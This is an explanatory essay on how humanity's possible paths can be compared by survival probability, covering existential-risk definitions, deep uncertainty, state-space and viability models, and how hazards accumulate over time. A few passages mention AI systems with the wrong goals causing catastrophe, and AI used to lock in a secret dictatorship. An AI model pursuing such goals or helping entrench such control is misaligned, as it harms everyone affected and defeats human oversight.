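# Comparing humanity's possible paths by their survival probabilities, and why such probabilities give no guarantee

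## Existential risk, deep uncertainty and what a guarantee would be

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable development. Researchers who study the long-term future sometimes estimate humanity's survival probability, which is the chance that it avoids every such event, either over a stated period or forever. Different choices, such as developing a technology quickly or slowly, may set humanity on different paths, each with its own survival probability. A natural way to choose between paths is to compare these probabilities and take the safer one. This method belongs to decision theory and the philosophy of the long-term future. Its users must decide what counts as survival and what a probability could mean for something that has never happened.

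### What counts as survival

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life of any species, so descendants who were no longer *Homo sapiens* would still count. He uses "technological maturity" to mean a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

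| Class | What happens | Forms it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Any premature extinction, even one that some theories of value rate as benign |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Collapse without recovery; a plateau far below maturity; repeated collapse and recovery |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Humanity never puts its technology to good use, or makes a good start that is bound to decay |
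| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | For example, an encounter with hostile extraterrestrials |

A small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, without using the powerful technology available to it, might survive that way for a very long time. Bostrom counts this as a flawed realization, and as an existential catastrophe if nothing reverses it. But if humanity dies out in the heat death of the universe after realizing a reasonably large part of its potential, he calls that an existential success. He calls any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe an "OK outcome", and his rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximize the probability of one.

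An estimate that covers only extinction will therefore tend to overstate survival in Bostrom's sense, since it leaves out futures in which humanity fails without dying out. Survival in this sense also depends on a value judgement, because Bostrom says that flawed realization and subsequent ruination are partly evaluative. One of his examples is a future in which rich and capable machines have replaced biological minds but lack consciousness. Two forecasters could agree on the chance of that future and still report different survival probabilities, because only one of them thinks that something worth having has survived.

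### Frequency, chance and credence

Suppose someone gives a path a 90% chance of survival. The figure could be a frequency, the share of cases in which a thing happens. Frequencies are easier to check than other probabilities, but they are the hardest to apply here because humanity has only one history, which is unfinished. *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a coin that is never tossed has no frequency of heads. A coin tossed once has a frequency of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias.

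A frequentist could count extinctions in a wider class, such as mammal species, but the answer would then depend on the class chosen. The encyclopedia's example is a man's chance of living to 80, which differs depending on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or male non-smokers. The problem is worse for humanity, because no other known species shares the features that matter most to the risk, such as nuclear weapons. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, therefore held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person, and the same reasoning seems to apply to a single species.

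Physical chance is a property of a situation, regardless of what anyone believes. A radium atom, for example, has a chance of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year. Some philosophers hold that a single occasion can have such a chance, or propensity. If so, an event without precedent can have one too. Critics reply that calling this property a "propensity" does little to explain what it is.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) describes a further difficulty with probabilities in human history. If the laws of microphysics are deterministic, the future that actually comes about had a probability of 1 all along. She suggests that higher-level theories, such as theories of political systems, may have chances of their own. President Kennedy may have been referring to a chance of this kind when he put the probability of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban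 Missile Crisis between one in three and even. Such a chance may well exist, but nobody can rerun the crisis to measure it.

That leaves credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. People can have a credence in anything, including events that have never happened, which is both a strength and a weakness. The encyclopedia distinguishes how confident somebody is from how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Bostrom wants something close to the second, the credence an ideally reasonable observer should have given the evidence now available. Most survival probabilities are credences of roughly this kind, or attempts at them.

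Bostrom illustrates the idea with an empty cave. If you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, the cave is unsafe in the sense that matters for your decision, and you may be right to stay out even though there is no lion. The risk depends on what you know and when you know it. Fresh tracks at the entrance would raise the probability of a lion without changing anything inside. Similarly, the survival probability of a path can change because researchers have learned something, even though the path itself is as dangerous as before.

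### From Knight's uncertainty to deep uncertainty

Some credences have more evidence behind them than others. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight described an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that it holds both colours, while another knows that there are three red balls to every black one. Both can act on a probability, but the first has to assume that red is an even chance, while the second can base his 75% on the known proportions.

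Knight distinguished judgements of probability by their source. Someone can work out the chance of rolling a six by reasoning about the die, and an insurer can get the chance of a fire from the records of many roughly similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the factory can do neither, because too few similar decisions exist to tabulate, and can only make an estimate. Knight reserved "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes is known, by calculation or from statistics, and used "uncertainty" for cases like the manufacturer's.

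He did not think the line was sharp, since nothing is absolutely unique and there are nearly always some grounds for comparison. He also saw that people facing uncertainty still estimate a probability, and also judge how far to trust their estimate. He thought that in a single case, people would act the same way whether they had measured the probability or guessed it.

Much of the value of measurable risk comes from grouping similar cases. An insurer does not need to know which house will burn, because across thousands of houses the losses become a predictable cost. Knight found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any decision as wholly isolated, unless a whole fortune or a life was at stake. An existential catastrophe would put everyone in that exceptional position at once. Even if humanity knew the exact probability, it would have no other humanities to average its losses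 over.

Policy analysts later widened Knight's idea. In a study for the American research institute RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, defined deep uncertainty as the situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the conceptual models that relate the forces shaping the future;
- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
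- how to value the possible outcomes.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction to the field, still uses essentially this definition. Unlike Knight's, it covers disagreement as well as ignorance. Experts who each have a precise and confident survival probability are in deep uncertainty if their figures differ and nobody can settle which is right. The definition also covers people who have good numbers for the wrong model. Lempert and colleagues recall how badly forecasters did at predicting the sudden and peaceful end of the Cold War. They propose robust decision making, which means searching for strategies that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures.

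Existential risk looks like a clear case on all three counts, including the last, since people dispute which futures would be flawed. Bostrom concedes much of this, saying that most of the risk over the next century may lie in speculative scenarios for which no rigorous statistical or scientific method yields precise probabilities. He replies that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. That is correct, and it is a good reason to take the risk seriously. But it is much less help in ranking two risky paths, which requires knowing which one has the higher probability of survival.

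### Catastrophe before and after the fact

Even people who agree about values can be unsure whether an existential catastrophe has happened. Greaves asks whether an event should count as one because of how things turn out, or because of what it does to humanity's prospects at the time. On the first reading, an event is an existential catastrophe if it in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Nobody could then be sure, on the day a global dictatorship took over, that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, since the regime might fall. Helping a stranger across the road might also be one, if it led through an unforeseeable chain of births to a dictatorship a century later.

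The before-the-fact reading replaces value with expected value: the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Write E(V) for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(V; C) for its expected value supposing that event C happens, and E(V; X) for its expected value supposing that humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

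E(V) − E(V; C) > α × [E(V) − E(V; X)]

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Her case of a "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch" shows how the two readings differ. A regime takes over the world, with about a 1% chance that people will ever overthrow it. Suppose a free future is worth 100, and extinction and permanent dictatorship are both worth 0. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1, so on the before-the-fact reading it is a catastrophe as soon as it happens. On the after-the-fact reading, it has a 99% probability of being a catastrophe. The difference hardly matters here, but it would matter more if the chance of overthrow were 30%. On the after-the-fact reading, humanity would still have a 30% chance of having avoided catastrophe. On the before-the-fact reading, the takeover would cut expected value by 70%, which is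 an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, making the survival probability zero, but not if α is 90%. Anyone comparing survival figures from two sources would need to know which of these conventions each had used.

The before-the-fact reading also requires a choice of probabilities, and Greaves considers people's actual credences, the probabilities that the evidence supports, and objective chances. In her case "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. The rest of the population rationally remains hopeful until it learns the truth. If one simply updates the probabilities on this news, expected value collapses and the discovery counts as the catastrophe. That seems wrong, because the disaster came with the takeover. Greaves therefore considers only what an event would cause, not what it would be a sign of. With that proviso, she prefers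 the probabilities that the evidence supports, though she says that her argument is not conclusive and that a reader could reasonably choose objective chances. A drawback of her choice is that whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whose evidence one uses, and from what date.

### What a guarantee could be

Nobody can promise that a path is safe in the sense that catastrophe cannot happen on it. Bostrom mentions that a vacuum phase transition, a change in the physical state of space itself, might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could arrive at any moment. Even a probability of 1 is weaker than certainty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a fair coin could land heads forever, although the probability of that is zero in an endless run of independent tosses.

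A weaker promise is that the probability of catastrophe this century is below some limit, such as one in a thousand. Catastrophe could still happen, and we can barely test the limit because we observe only one history. The limit could have been correct even if catastrophe occurred, and a safe century would be the most likely outcome even if the risk were one in ten.

A bound that comes from a model gives a still weaker guarantee, that the probability is below one in a thousand if the model is right. Mathematics gives guarantees of this kind. The laws of large numbers state, roughly, that over many trials the frequency of an outcome will almost certainly settle at its probability. The proofs are sound, but they assume, for example, that the trials are independent and alike. According to the encyclopedia, nobody can know this about the world, so it has to be postulated. To remove the condition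 that the model is right, someone must judge how likely the model is to be wrong and how likely catastrophe would be in that case. Bostrom argues that for very small risks this judgement often matters more than the original calculation. The judgement is itself a credence, and there may be very little evidence for it.

People call all of these "guarantees", and they can easily turn a conditional bound into a promise of safety when they repeat it. Still, the person outside the cave has to go in or stay out, and will act on some estimate of the danger from the lion. Can survival probabilities guide humanity's choice of path in the same way, and what can't they guarantee, even when estimated as well as possible?

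## Representing possible futures as a space of states and paths

Comparing two paths requires a way to describe them. Physicists and engineers describe a changing system with a state space, a set of points that each represent one possible condition of the system. The state of a swinging pendulum is fixed by two numbers, its position and speed, and its motion traces a path through the space of all such pairs. Several writers have tried to describe civilization in the same way. They choose a few variables, mark some regions of the space as catastrophic, and look for paths that avoid them.

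### Technology, insight and coordination

Bostrom describes a space with three dimensions: technology, insight into how to use it, and global coordination. Ideally humanity would end up high on all three, but a small increase in one of them is not necessarily an improvement, and the shortest route to that state is not necessarily the safest. A civilization may be doomed if it acquires certain technologies before it has enough insight and coordination, even though it might have been fine had it acquired them later.

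Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time and coast in space for a very long time, but in midair it is burning fuel and cannot stay where it is. If the crew throttled back until the rocket just hovered, it would hold its position for longer and then crash. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom thinks humanity is in midair and should therefore look for a sustainable trajectory instead of a sustainable state.

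The analogy is a good warning against judging a path by how safe its next stretch looks. It is less useful for deciding whether to speed up, because the rocket in it is assumed to have enough fuel to escape and to be unable to land. Bostrom admits that engineers can work out the best rate of fuel consumption, whereas the problem of minimizing existential risk has no known solution.

The three dimensions also leave out whether humanity's values survive uncorrupted, which Bostrom cares about. Two civilizations could match in technology, insight and coordination but want very different things, so that one reaches an OK outcome and the other a flawed realization. A higher position on a single axis is also not always better. Bostrom notes that coordination strong enough to monitor everyone on Earth would create existential risks of its own, such as a permanent repressive regime.

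### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Once drawn, a ball cannot be put back. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and he attributes humanity's escape to luck.

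In that paper, he defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well below existential catastrophe. A civilization could recover from such an event, so the chance of drawing a black ball is not one minus the survival probability.

A more basic objection is that the danger of an invention depends on what people have already discovered, whereas the colour of a ball in an ordinary urn is fixed before anyone draws it. A cheap way to make a deadly virus would be far more dangerous in a world without rapid vaccines than in one that already had them. Bostrom allows for this when he writes of vulnerabilities that open and close. The danger lasts from the harmful discovery until protective technology arrives or people lose the ability to do the harm, and it is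 permanent if neither happens.

When the order of draws matters, the urn model can be used to argue for opposite policies. Suppose the urn holds two balls, a danger and its antidote. Someone who draws one ball at a time meets the danger unprotected half the time, whereas someone who draws both at once never does. Faster and broader research could therefore be safer if every danger has an antidote, but if some dangers have none, it only means drawing them sooner.

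Each state can list everything discovered so far, not merely how many discoveries there have been. But with only 20 possible inventions there are already more than a million such lists, and someone would have to judge how dangerous each one is, so people usually use two or three summary variables instead.

### Distance from a good or a bad future

Shovelain and Kristoffersson, of the research group Convergence, build a model with two coordinates, using artificial intelligence as their example. One coordinate is the world's distance from a stably bad future, in which "unfriendly" AI has caused an existential catastrophe. The other is its distance from a stably good future, in which society has enough wisdom and coordination to secure itself against existential risk, perhaps with the help of friendly AI. The present world is a positive distance from both. When either coordinate drops below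 zero, the world enters that future and stays there, so mathematicians would call both futures absorbing states.

A picture like this can help people find where they disagree. Two researchers may expect a safety programme to bend the path by the same amount, but one thinks it will come too late because she believes the world is already much closer to the bad future.

Since nobody knows the world's exact position, Shovelain and Kristoffersson represent it with a probability distribution over points rather than a single point. They update this distribution with a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities of going from each state to each other state in one step. Multiplying the distribution by the matrix gives the distribution one step later, and repeating this gives a kind of random walk that drifts in some direction.

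In a small example with invented numbers, the world can be in catastrophe, near catastrophe, near safety or in safety. From near catastrophe, it has a 20% chance of falling into catastrophe, a 50% chance of staying put and a 30% chance of moving to near safety. From near safety, it has a 10% chance of slipping back to near catastrophe, a 60% chance of staying put and a 30% chance of reaching safety. It is equally likely to start in either of the two middle states.

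| | Catastrophe | Near catastrophe | Near safety | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| After one step | 10% | 30% | 45% | 15% |
| After two steps | 16% | 19.5% | 36% | 28.5% |
| In the end | 29.4% | 0% | 0% | 70.6% |

The starting distribution and the matrix fully determine the survival probability, which is about 71%. Models that follow civilization through stages such as collapse and recovery use the same mathematics. The calculation assumes that the next step depends only on the present state, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next, such as which inventions people have made. It also assumes that safety is permanent. Bostrom's category of subsequent ruination covers the possibility that a good future might still go wrong, although he thinks this could be extremely unlikely for a civilization that has spread over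 many colonies and has few dangerous discoveries left to make.

Shovelain and Kristoffersson leave several things open. The shape of a path does not show how fast the world moves along it, and they expect sudden jumps when someone has a key insight. They also consider measurement unfinished, since nobody knows all the possible designs for advanced AI or can sample them. The largest gap is that they do not settle on a definition of distance, though they suggest hours of work, bits of information, computing time, calendar time and probability as candidates.

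Which future is closer can depend on whether distance is measured in work or in calendar time. Suppose that the good future is 100 researcher-years of work away and 50 people are working towards it, while the bad future is 10 researcher-years away and only two people are working towards it, perhaps unwittingly. The bad future is ten times closer in work, but the good one would arrive first, in two years rather than five. One reader of the article suggested that if the distances were 100 and 10, funders could reject any project that did not advance the good future at least ten times as far as the bad one. With distances of two and five, the same rule would require only two-fifths as much progress towards the good future as towards the bad one, so it would accept some projects that advance the bad future more.

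Using probability as the distance would avoid this clash of units, but it would require knowing the chance of catastrophe from each position before drawing the map, when the map is supposed to help find those chances.

The choice of variables can depend on values too. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four types of trajectory, in which civilization stays roughly as it is, suffers a catastrophe, goes through a radical technological transformation, or expands into space. Some futures would fit more than one type. Baum and colleagues draw these trajectories as lines on a graph over time, but deliberately leave the vertical axis unlabelled because population and economic output may mean little in the very distant future, and ethical theories differ on what to plot, such as total or average wellbeing. They cite an estimate that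 people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and say that if animal welfare counts, the world's total value may already be negative. If so, a level line would represent a bad future.

### Which states can stay safe

We can answer some questions about paths without probabilities. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed, studies whether a changing system can stay within given limits. *Overview and Organization* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) describes uses that range from biological evolution to economics.

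The main idea is the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one policy keeps the system within the limits forever. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards a cliff edge one metre away has not yet gone over, but it is already outside the kernel because it cannot brake in time. The related capture basin is the set of states from which some policy reaches a chosen target in finite time.

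A computer can estimate the kernel on a grid of points. It starts with every acceptable point, removes those from which no available action leads to another remaining point, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) warn in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* that the result generally includes some points outside the true kernel, which makes the estimate too optimistic. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) describes a more cautious method, which uses a set of acceptable states in which some policy can keep the system. Any such set must lie inside the kernel, so this method is better for anyone who wants a guarantee.

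*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) uses the theory to classify the situations humanity might be in. It pictures humanity in a boat on a river that runs through sunny (desirable) and dark (undesirable) country. In a "shelter", the boat stays in the sun even if nobody rows. In a "backwater", it can stay in the sun only if people keep rowing forever, and it can no longer reach a shelter. The paper's example is a "machine world", where humanity can stay in the sun by controlling nature in every detail, but can never reach a shelter because the ecosystem has changed irreversibly. From a "trench", the boat can never get back to the sun. In a "lake", the crew must choose between rowing forever to stay in the sun and passing through the dark to reach a shelter.

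Kittel and colleagues looked for these regions in a model with three variables: excess carbon in the atmosphere, world economic output, and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. They required excess carbon to stay below 345 billion tonnes and output above $40 trillion a year. They put the world of the mid-2010s at about 240 billion tonnes and $70 trillion, which in the model is a lake where humanity has limited time to choose between two paths. It could hold down growth indefinitely and stay within the limits, or it could push the energy transition, break the carbon limit for a while, and end up in a shelter. The model is deliberately simple, and Kittel and colleagues call some of its inputs very coarse guesses, so its results are weak evidence about the real world. But it does show that two paths can offer different kinds of safety, which a single survival probability would hide.

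If the dark region is existential catastrophe itself, nobody can pass through it to reach a shelter, because it is all trench, with no way out. A path can still pass through hardship or extra danger, as Bostrom's rocket does. In *A thought experiment on sustainable management of the Earth system*, Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges give each generation an option that is certain to lead to high wellbeing, but only after one generation of suffering. People who agreed on every probability might still disagree about whether to take it.

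The ordinary kernel takes for granted that a policy will work as planned. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, extend the idea to systems with random shocks. Their stochastic viability kernel, for a confidence level β, is the set of states from which some policy keeps the system within its limits for the whole period with a probability of at least β. To find it, they calculate the highest achievable survival probability, V, working backwards from the final time. In simplified form, V is 1 for every acceptable state at the end and 0 for every unacceptable state at any time. For an acceptable state x at an earlier time t,

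V(t, x) = the maximum, over available actions, of the expected value of V(t + 1, next state)

This is the number that someone comparing paths by survival would like to have, since it gives the best chance available from each state.

One example is a marker on a line that must stay at −1, 0 or 1 for 40 periods. In each period, the player has to move it one step left or right. A shock then pushes it one step left with a probability of 1%, or one step right with a probability of 1%. From an edge, the player can move it to the middle, where no single shock can push it out. But from the middle, the player has to move it to an edge, where a shock in the same direction pushes it out.

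Doyen and De Lara report that the best policy has a survival probability of about 67%, but their stated rules give about 82%. Under those rules, the marker is in the middle roughly every other period, so it is exposed to a 1% risk about 20 times, and 0.99 to the power of 20 is about 0.82. Their printed matrix leaves the marker in the middle in calm periods, when it should have moved to an edge, so it is exposed to the risk about 40 times. This small error in a three-state model changed the survival probability by 15 percentage points, which could easily be more than the difference between two paths being compared.

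### Counting paths

Without an agreed model of what drives each step, we can count the safe paths, but their share may not be the probability of survival, because some paths may be more likely than others. For example, suppose technology, T, and safeguards, S, each start at 0 and rise to 3, one step at a time, and catastrophe occurs if T gets two steps ahead of S. A path is an order in which to take the six steps, and there are 20 of them. Four begin with two technology steps and fail at once. Two more fail at the fourth step (T, S, T, T and S, T, T, T). The other 14, or 70% of the paths, are safe.

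A fair coin could instead pick each step until one variable reaches 3, after which the other catches up. The chance of two technology steps at the start is 1/4. The chance of one step of each kind is 1/2, and two technology steps then follow with a probability of 1/4, which adds another 1/8. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 3/8, and the chance of survival is 62.5%. The 70% figure is correct only if all 20 orders are equally likely, as they would be if someone shuffled three T cards and three S cards. After one T card, only two of the remaining five cards are T, so a second T is less likely than with a coin.

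A government that controlled the order of steps could do much better, since strict alternation is always safe. Of the 16 combinations of T and S, 13 are not catastrophic, and all 13 belong to the viability kernel because whenever technology is ahead, the next step can be a safeguard. Suppose the government always aims for a safeguard while any remain, but gets a technology step by mistake one time in ten. Its chance of survival is 98.8% from the start, but 89.1% if the first step is a technology step. At a confidence level of 95%, the stochastic kernel would therefore include the starting point but not the state one technology step later.

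| How the order of steps comes about | Survival probability |
|---|---|
| All 20 orders are equally likely | 70% |
| A fair coin picks each step until one variable reaches 3 | 62.5% |
| A government aims for safeguards first and succeeds nine times in ten | 98.8% |
| Technology and safeguards strictly alternate | 100% |

The space, the paths and the definition of catastrophe are the same in every row. The count also depends on how finely the steps are divided. If a historian recorded each technology step as two half-steps, there would be 84 paths, 70 of them safe, and the safe share would rise from 70% to 83% although nothing in the world had changed. Counting paths therefore gives no probability until someone has weighted them, and the weights have to come from knowledge of why people take one step rather than another.

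Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, define survivability as the probability that a system starting from a random state stays within a desirable region up to a given time. In a carbon-cycle model that they study, some starting states eventually lead to a world rich in plants but do not count as surviving, because the land first becomes almost bare, which they assume would destroy civilization. Calculating survivability requires choosing how likely each starting state is, and they say this choice should reflect what is known about the disturbances a system will face. If every starting state is equally likely, survivability is the share of the volume of starting states from which the system stays in the desirable region until the given time.

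A region's volume depends on the coordinates. Kittel and colleagues had to fit quantities with no upper limit into a finite space, so they replaced the amount of carbon, A, with A/(240 + A), where 240 is roughly the current amount in billions of tonnes. The acceptable range, from 0 to 345, then takes up 59% of the axis. If they had used 1,000 instead of 240, it would have taken up 26%. This choice does not change which region a state belongs to, and Kittel and colleagues use volumes only to see how the regions change as policies get stronger or weaker. But if the volumes were read as probabilities, those probabilities would change with the choice of scale.

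The same problem affects beliefs about a single number. One example is the hazard, the probability of catastrophe in one period given survival up to that period. Someone who has no idea what it is might treat all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which puts a probability of only 1% on hazards below 0.01. Someone unsure even of its order of magnitude might spread belief evenly over the six factors of ten between one in a million and 1. Four of those six lie below 0.01, so this "log-uniform" belief puts about 67% there. The average hazard is 50% for the first person and about 7% for the second. If the second person's range went down to one in a trillion, the probability of a hazard below 0.01 would rise to 83%.

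Two people with the same evidence can assign very different probabilities to the same claim, even if both spread their belief evenly over the possible values of the hazard, because they may measure the hazard over different periods. Suppose one treats every value of the hazard per century as equally likely, and so gives a 50% probability to the claim that humanity is more likely than not to survive the next century. The other treats every value of the hazard per decade as equally likely, and assumes that the hazard stays the same for all ten decades. Humanity is then more likely than not to survive the century only if the hazard per decade is below about 6.7%, so this person gives the claim a probability of about 6.7%.

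## How risk accumulates over time and when long survival is possible

Humanity gets through the future one period at a time. To survive three centuries, it has to survive the first, then the second, then the third. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the hazards of successive periods, the probability of surviving n of them is

S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

The periods do not have to be independent, because each hazard is already the probability of catastrophe given survival up to that point.

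A constant hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to a risk of about 9.5% over a century, because 0.999^100 is about 0.905. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. With a smaller constant hazard, the chance of survival falls more slowly, but the chance of surviving forever is still zero unless the hazard itself is zero.

Permanent survival therefore requires the hazard to keep falling, but even that may not be enough. Suppose the hazard is 1/2 in the first period, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The hazard falls towards zero, but so does the chance of surviving n periods, which is 1/(n + 1). If the hazard falls faster, to 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never drops below 50%.

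If every period's hazard h is below 1, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the hazards add up to a finite number. The chance of surviving a period is 1 − h, which is never more than e^(−h), so the chance of surviving a run of periods is at most e to the power of minus the sum of their hazards. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, the hazards from some period onwards add up to less than 1/2. The chance of catastrophe in at least one of those periods cannot exceed that total, so the chance of surviving them all is more than 1/2. The finitely many earlier periods each multiply this chance by a number above zero, so the chance of surviving forever is also above zero.

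Existential security is a condition in which the remaining hazard is so low, or falls so fast, that long survival is likely. The sum of the hazard over all future centuries need not be finite. For example, a constant hazard of one in a million per century has an infinite sum, but it leaves a 99% chance of surviving the next million years.

### Copies and common causes

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asks how anything, from a species to the data on a hard drive, could survive indefinitely. In one family of examples, the chance of surviving is p in the first year, p to the power b in the second, p to the power b² in the third, and so on, where b is between 0 and 1. The exponents add up to 1/(1 − b), which Eubanks calls the "years at risk", because surviving forever is as likely as surviving that many years at the first year's risk. If b is 0.6, the years at risk are 2.5, so something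 with a 90% chance of surviving the first year has about a 77% chance of surviving forever.

The years at risk can also be very large even when the sum is finite, so permanent survival can be possible without being likely. Eubanks gives a slower sequence in which the chance of surviving year n is e to the power of −c/n^(1 + ε), for some small ε. The years at risk are then at least 1/ε. If ε is 0.01, even a 99% chance of surviving the first year leaves at most a 37% chance of surviving forever.

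Adding backup copies is one way to make the hazard fall. Eubanks imagines someone who keeps data on one hard drive in the first year, adds another in a separate place every year, and rebuilds any that fail. If each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a year, the chance that they all fail is 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third. The data have a 28.9% chance of lasting forever, which rises to 58% if they survive the first year, when most of the danger occurs.

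*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that the number of copies need only grow with the logarithm of time for indefinite survival to be possible. At the same failure rate, growing to about 17 copies after 1,000 years and 34 after a million would be fast enough. Growing to only 10 and 20 copies over those periods would be too slow, because the yearly hazard would fall only in inverse proportion to time.

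This depends on the copies failing independently. If there is also a constant chance, however small, that something destroys every copy at once, the chance of lasting forever is zero again. If that chance is 0.1% a year, no number of drives can raise the chance of lasting 1,000 years above 37%. Partial dependence does less harm. If half of the copies always fail together, only about twice as many are needed under Sandberg and Armstrong's formula. But they expect that in practice, risks common to all the copies will dominate, including faults in the system meant to detect and replace lost copies.

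The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that settling other planets would mainly protect humanity against the smaller existential risks, such as asteroid strikes, which would rarely hit two planets at once. He cites estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that put natural existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000, and total existential risk this century at one in six. Much of the difference comes from engineered diseases and from AI systems with the wrong goals, either of which could spread between nearby planets. Settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare, but Thorstad thinks building them would take many millennia.

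A civilization without independent copies has to rely on foresight. In a game Eubanks describes, acting on odd-numbered turns is safe until turn 999, when it is fatal. A varied population survives because some of its members happen not to act on that turn. A single player that has learned the pattern from 499 safe turns dies unless it works out a deeper rule in time. It must therefore keep getting better at prediction, and Eubanks adds that it faces further problems if it can modify itself.

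### When nobody knows the hazard

Suppose that the hazard is the same in every period, but we know only that it lies between 0 and 1, and we treat every value as equally likely. The chance of surviving T periods is then the average of (1 − h)^T over all possible values of h:

∫₀¹ (1 − h)^T dh = 1/(T + 1)

The average hazard is 50%. If we knew that the hazard was exactly 50%, the chance of surviving ten periods would be about 0.1%, but because we do not know it, the chance is 9.1%. Over 100 periods, the chance is about 1%, compared with less than one in a million trillion trillion for the known hazard. Not knowing the hazard therefore slows the decline, but the chance of surviving T periods, 1/(T + 1), still tends to zero as T grows.

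This is the same survival curve that the falling hazards of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 produced. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains why a constant but unknown hazard can look like a falling one. Each period that something survives is evidence that its hazard was low all along. Ord compares this to a radioactive particle with an unknown half-life. The longer it lasts, the more additional time we should expect it to last, although the particle itself has not changed. Similarly, a falling estimate of humanity's hazard would not show that humanity was becoming safer.

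After many periods, nearly all of the remaining chance of survival comes from the possibility that the hazard is very close to zero. Ord notes that the effect fades if the hazard is certain to be above some minimum. For example, if the hazard is equally likely to be anywhere between 1% and 100%, the chance of surviving T periods becomes 0.99^T/(T + 1). Over 1,000 periods, this is about 23,000 times lower than it would be without the 1% minimum, and the expected number of periods survived drops from infinity to fewer than four. Very little evidence could distinguish these two beliefs, so we should put little weight on an average lifespan calculated from either.

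The probability of survival stays above zero in the long run if we allow some chance that the hazards have a finite sum. Someone who gives a 10% credence to hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on must give at least a 5% probability to surviving forever, whatever they believe about the other 90%. Over a long enough period, this possibility may account for almost all of the estimated probability of survival.

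Uncertainty about the hazard can also change which path looks safer. Suppose one path has a known hazard of 10% per period, while another has a constant hazard that is equally likely to be 1% or 30% per period. The second path's average hazard is 15.5%, so the first path is safer over a single period. But over ten periods, the first path has a 35% chance of survival and the second has a 47% chance, because there is a 50% chance that its hazard is only 1%. The second path is ahead from the seventh period onwards. Using its average hazard to calculate survival over ten periods would wrongly rank the first path as safer.

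### State risk and transition risk

A state risk builds up with the time spent in some condition. As long as humanity cannot deflect asteroids, for example, each year brings another chance of being hit. A transition risk comes from moving from one condition to another, such as when people first use a powerful new technology. Moving faster shortens exposure to state risks, but it may make a transition more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare.

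Suppose a slow path takes twenty decades to reach safety, while a fast path takes three decades but is more dangerous in each.

| Path | Chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|
| Twenty decades at a hazard of 0.5% per decade | 90.5% |
| Three decades at a hazard of 2% per decade | 94.1% |
| Three decades at a hazard of 4% per decade | 88.5% |

The fast path can still be safer overall if it is four times as dangerous per decade, but not if it is eight times as dangerous. The ranking reverses at a hazard of about 3.3%.

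The table assumes that the danger ends on arrival. The fast path arrives 17 decades earlier, so it is exposed to any remaining hazard for 17 more decades. With a hazard of 2% per decade before arrival, the fast path would be less safe than the slow one over the full 200 years if the hazard after arrival exceeded about 0.23% per decade. A one-off transition risk of more than about 3.9% would also cancel its advantage, if the slow path avoided that risk.

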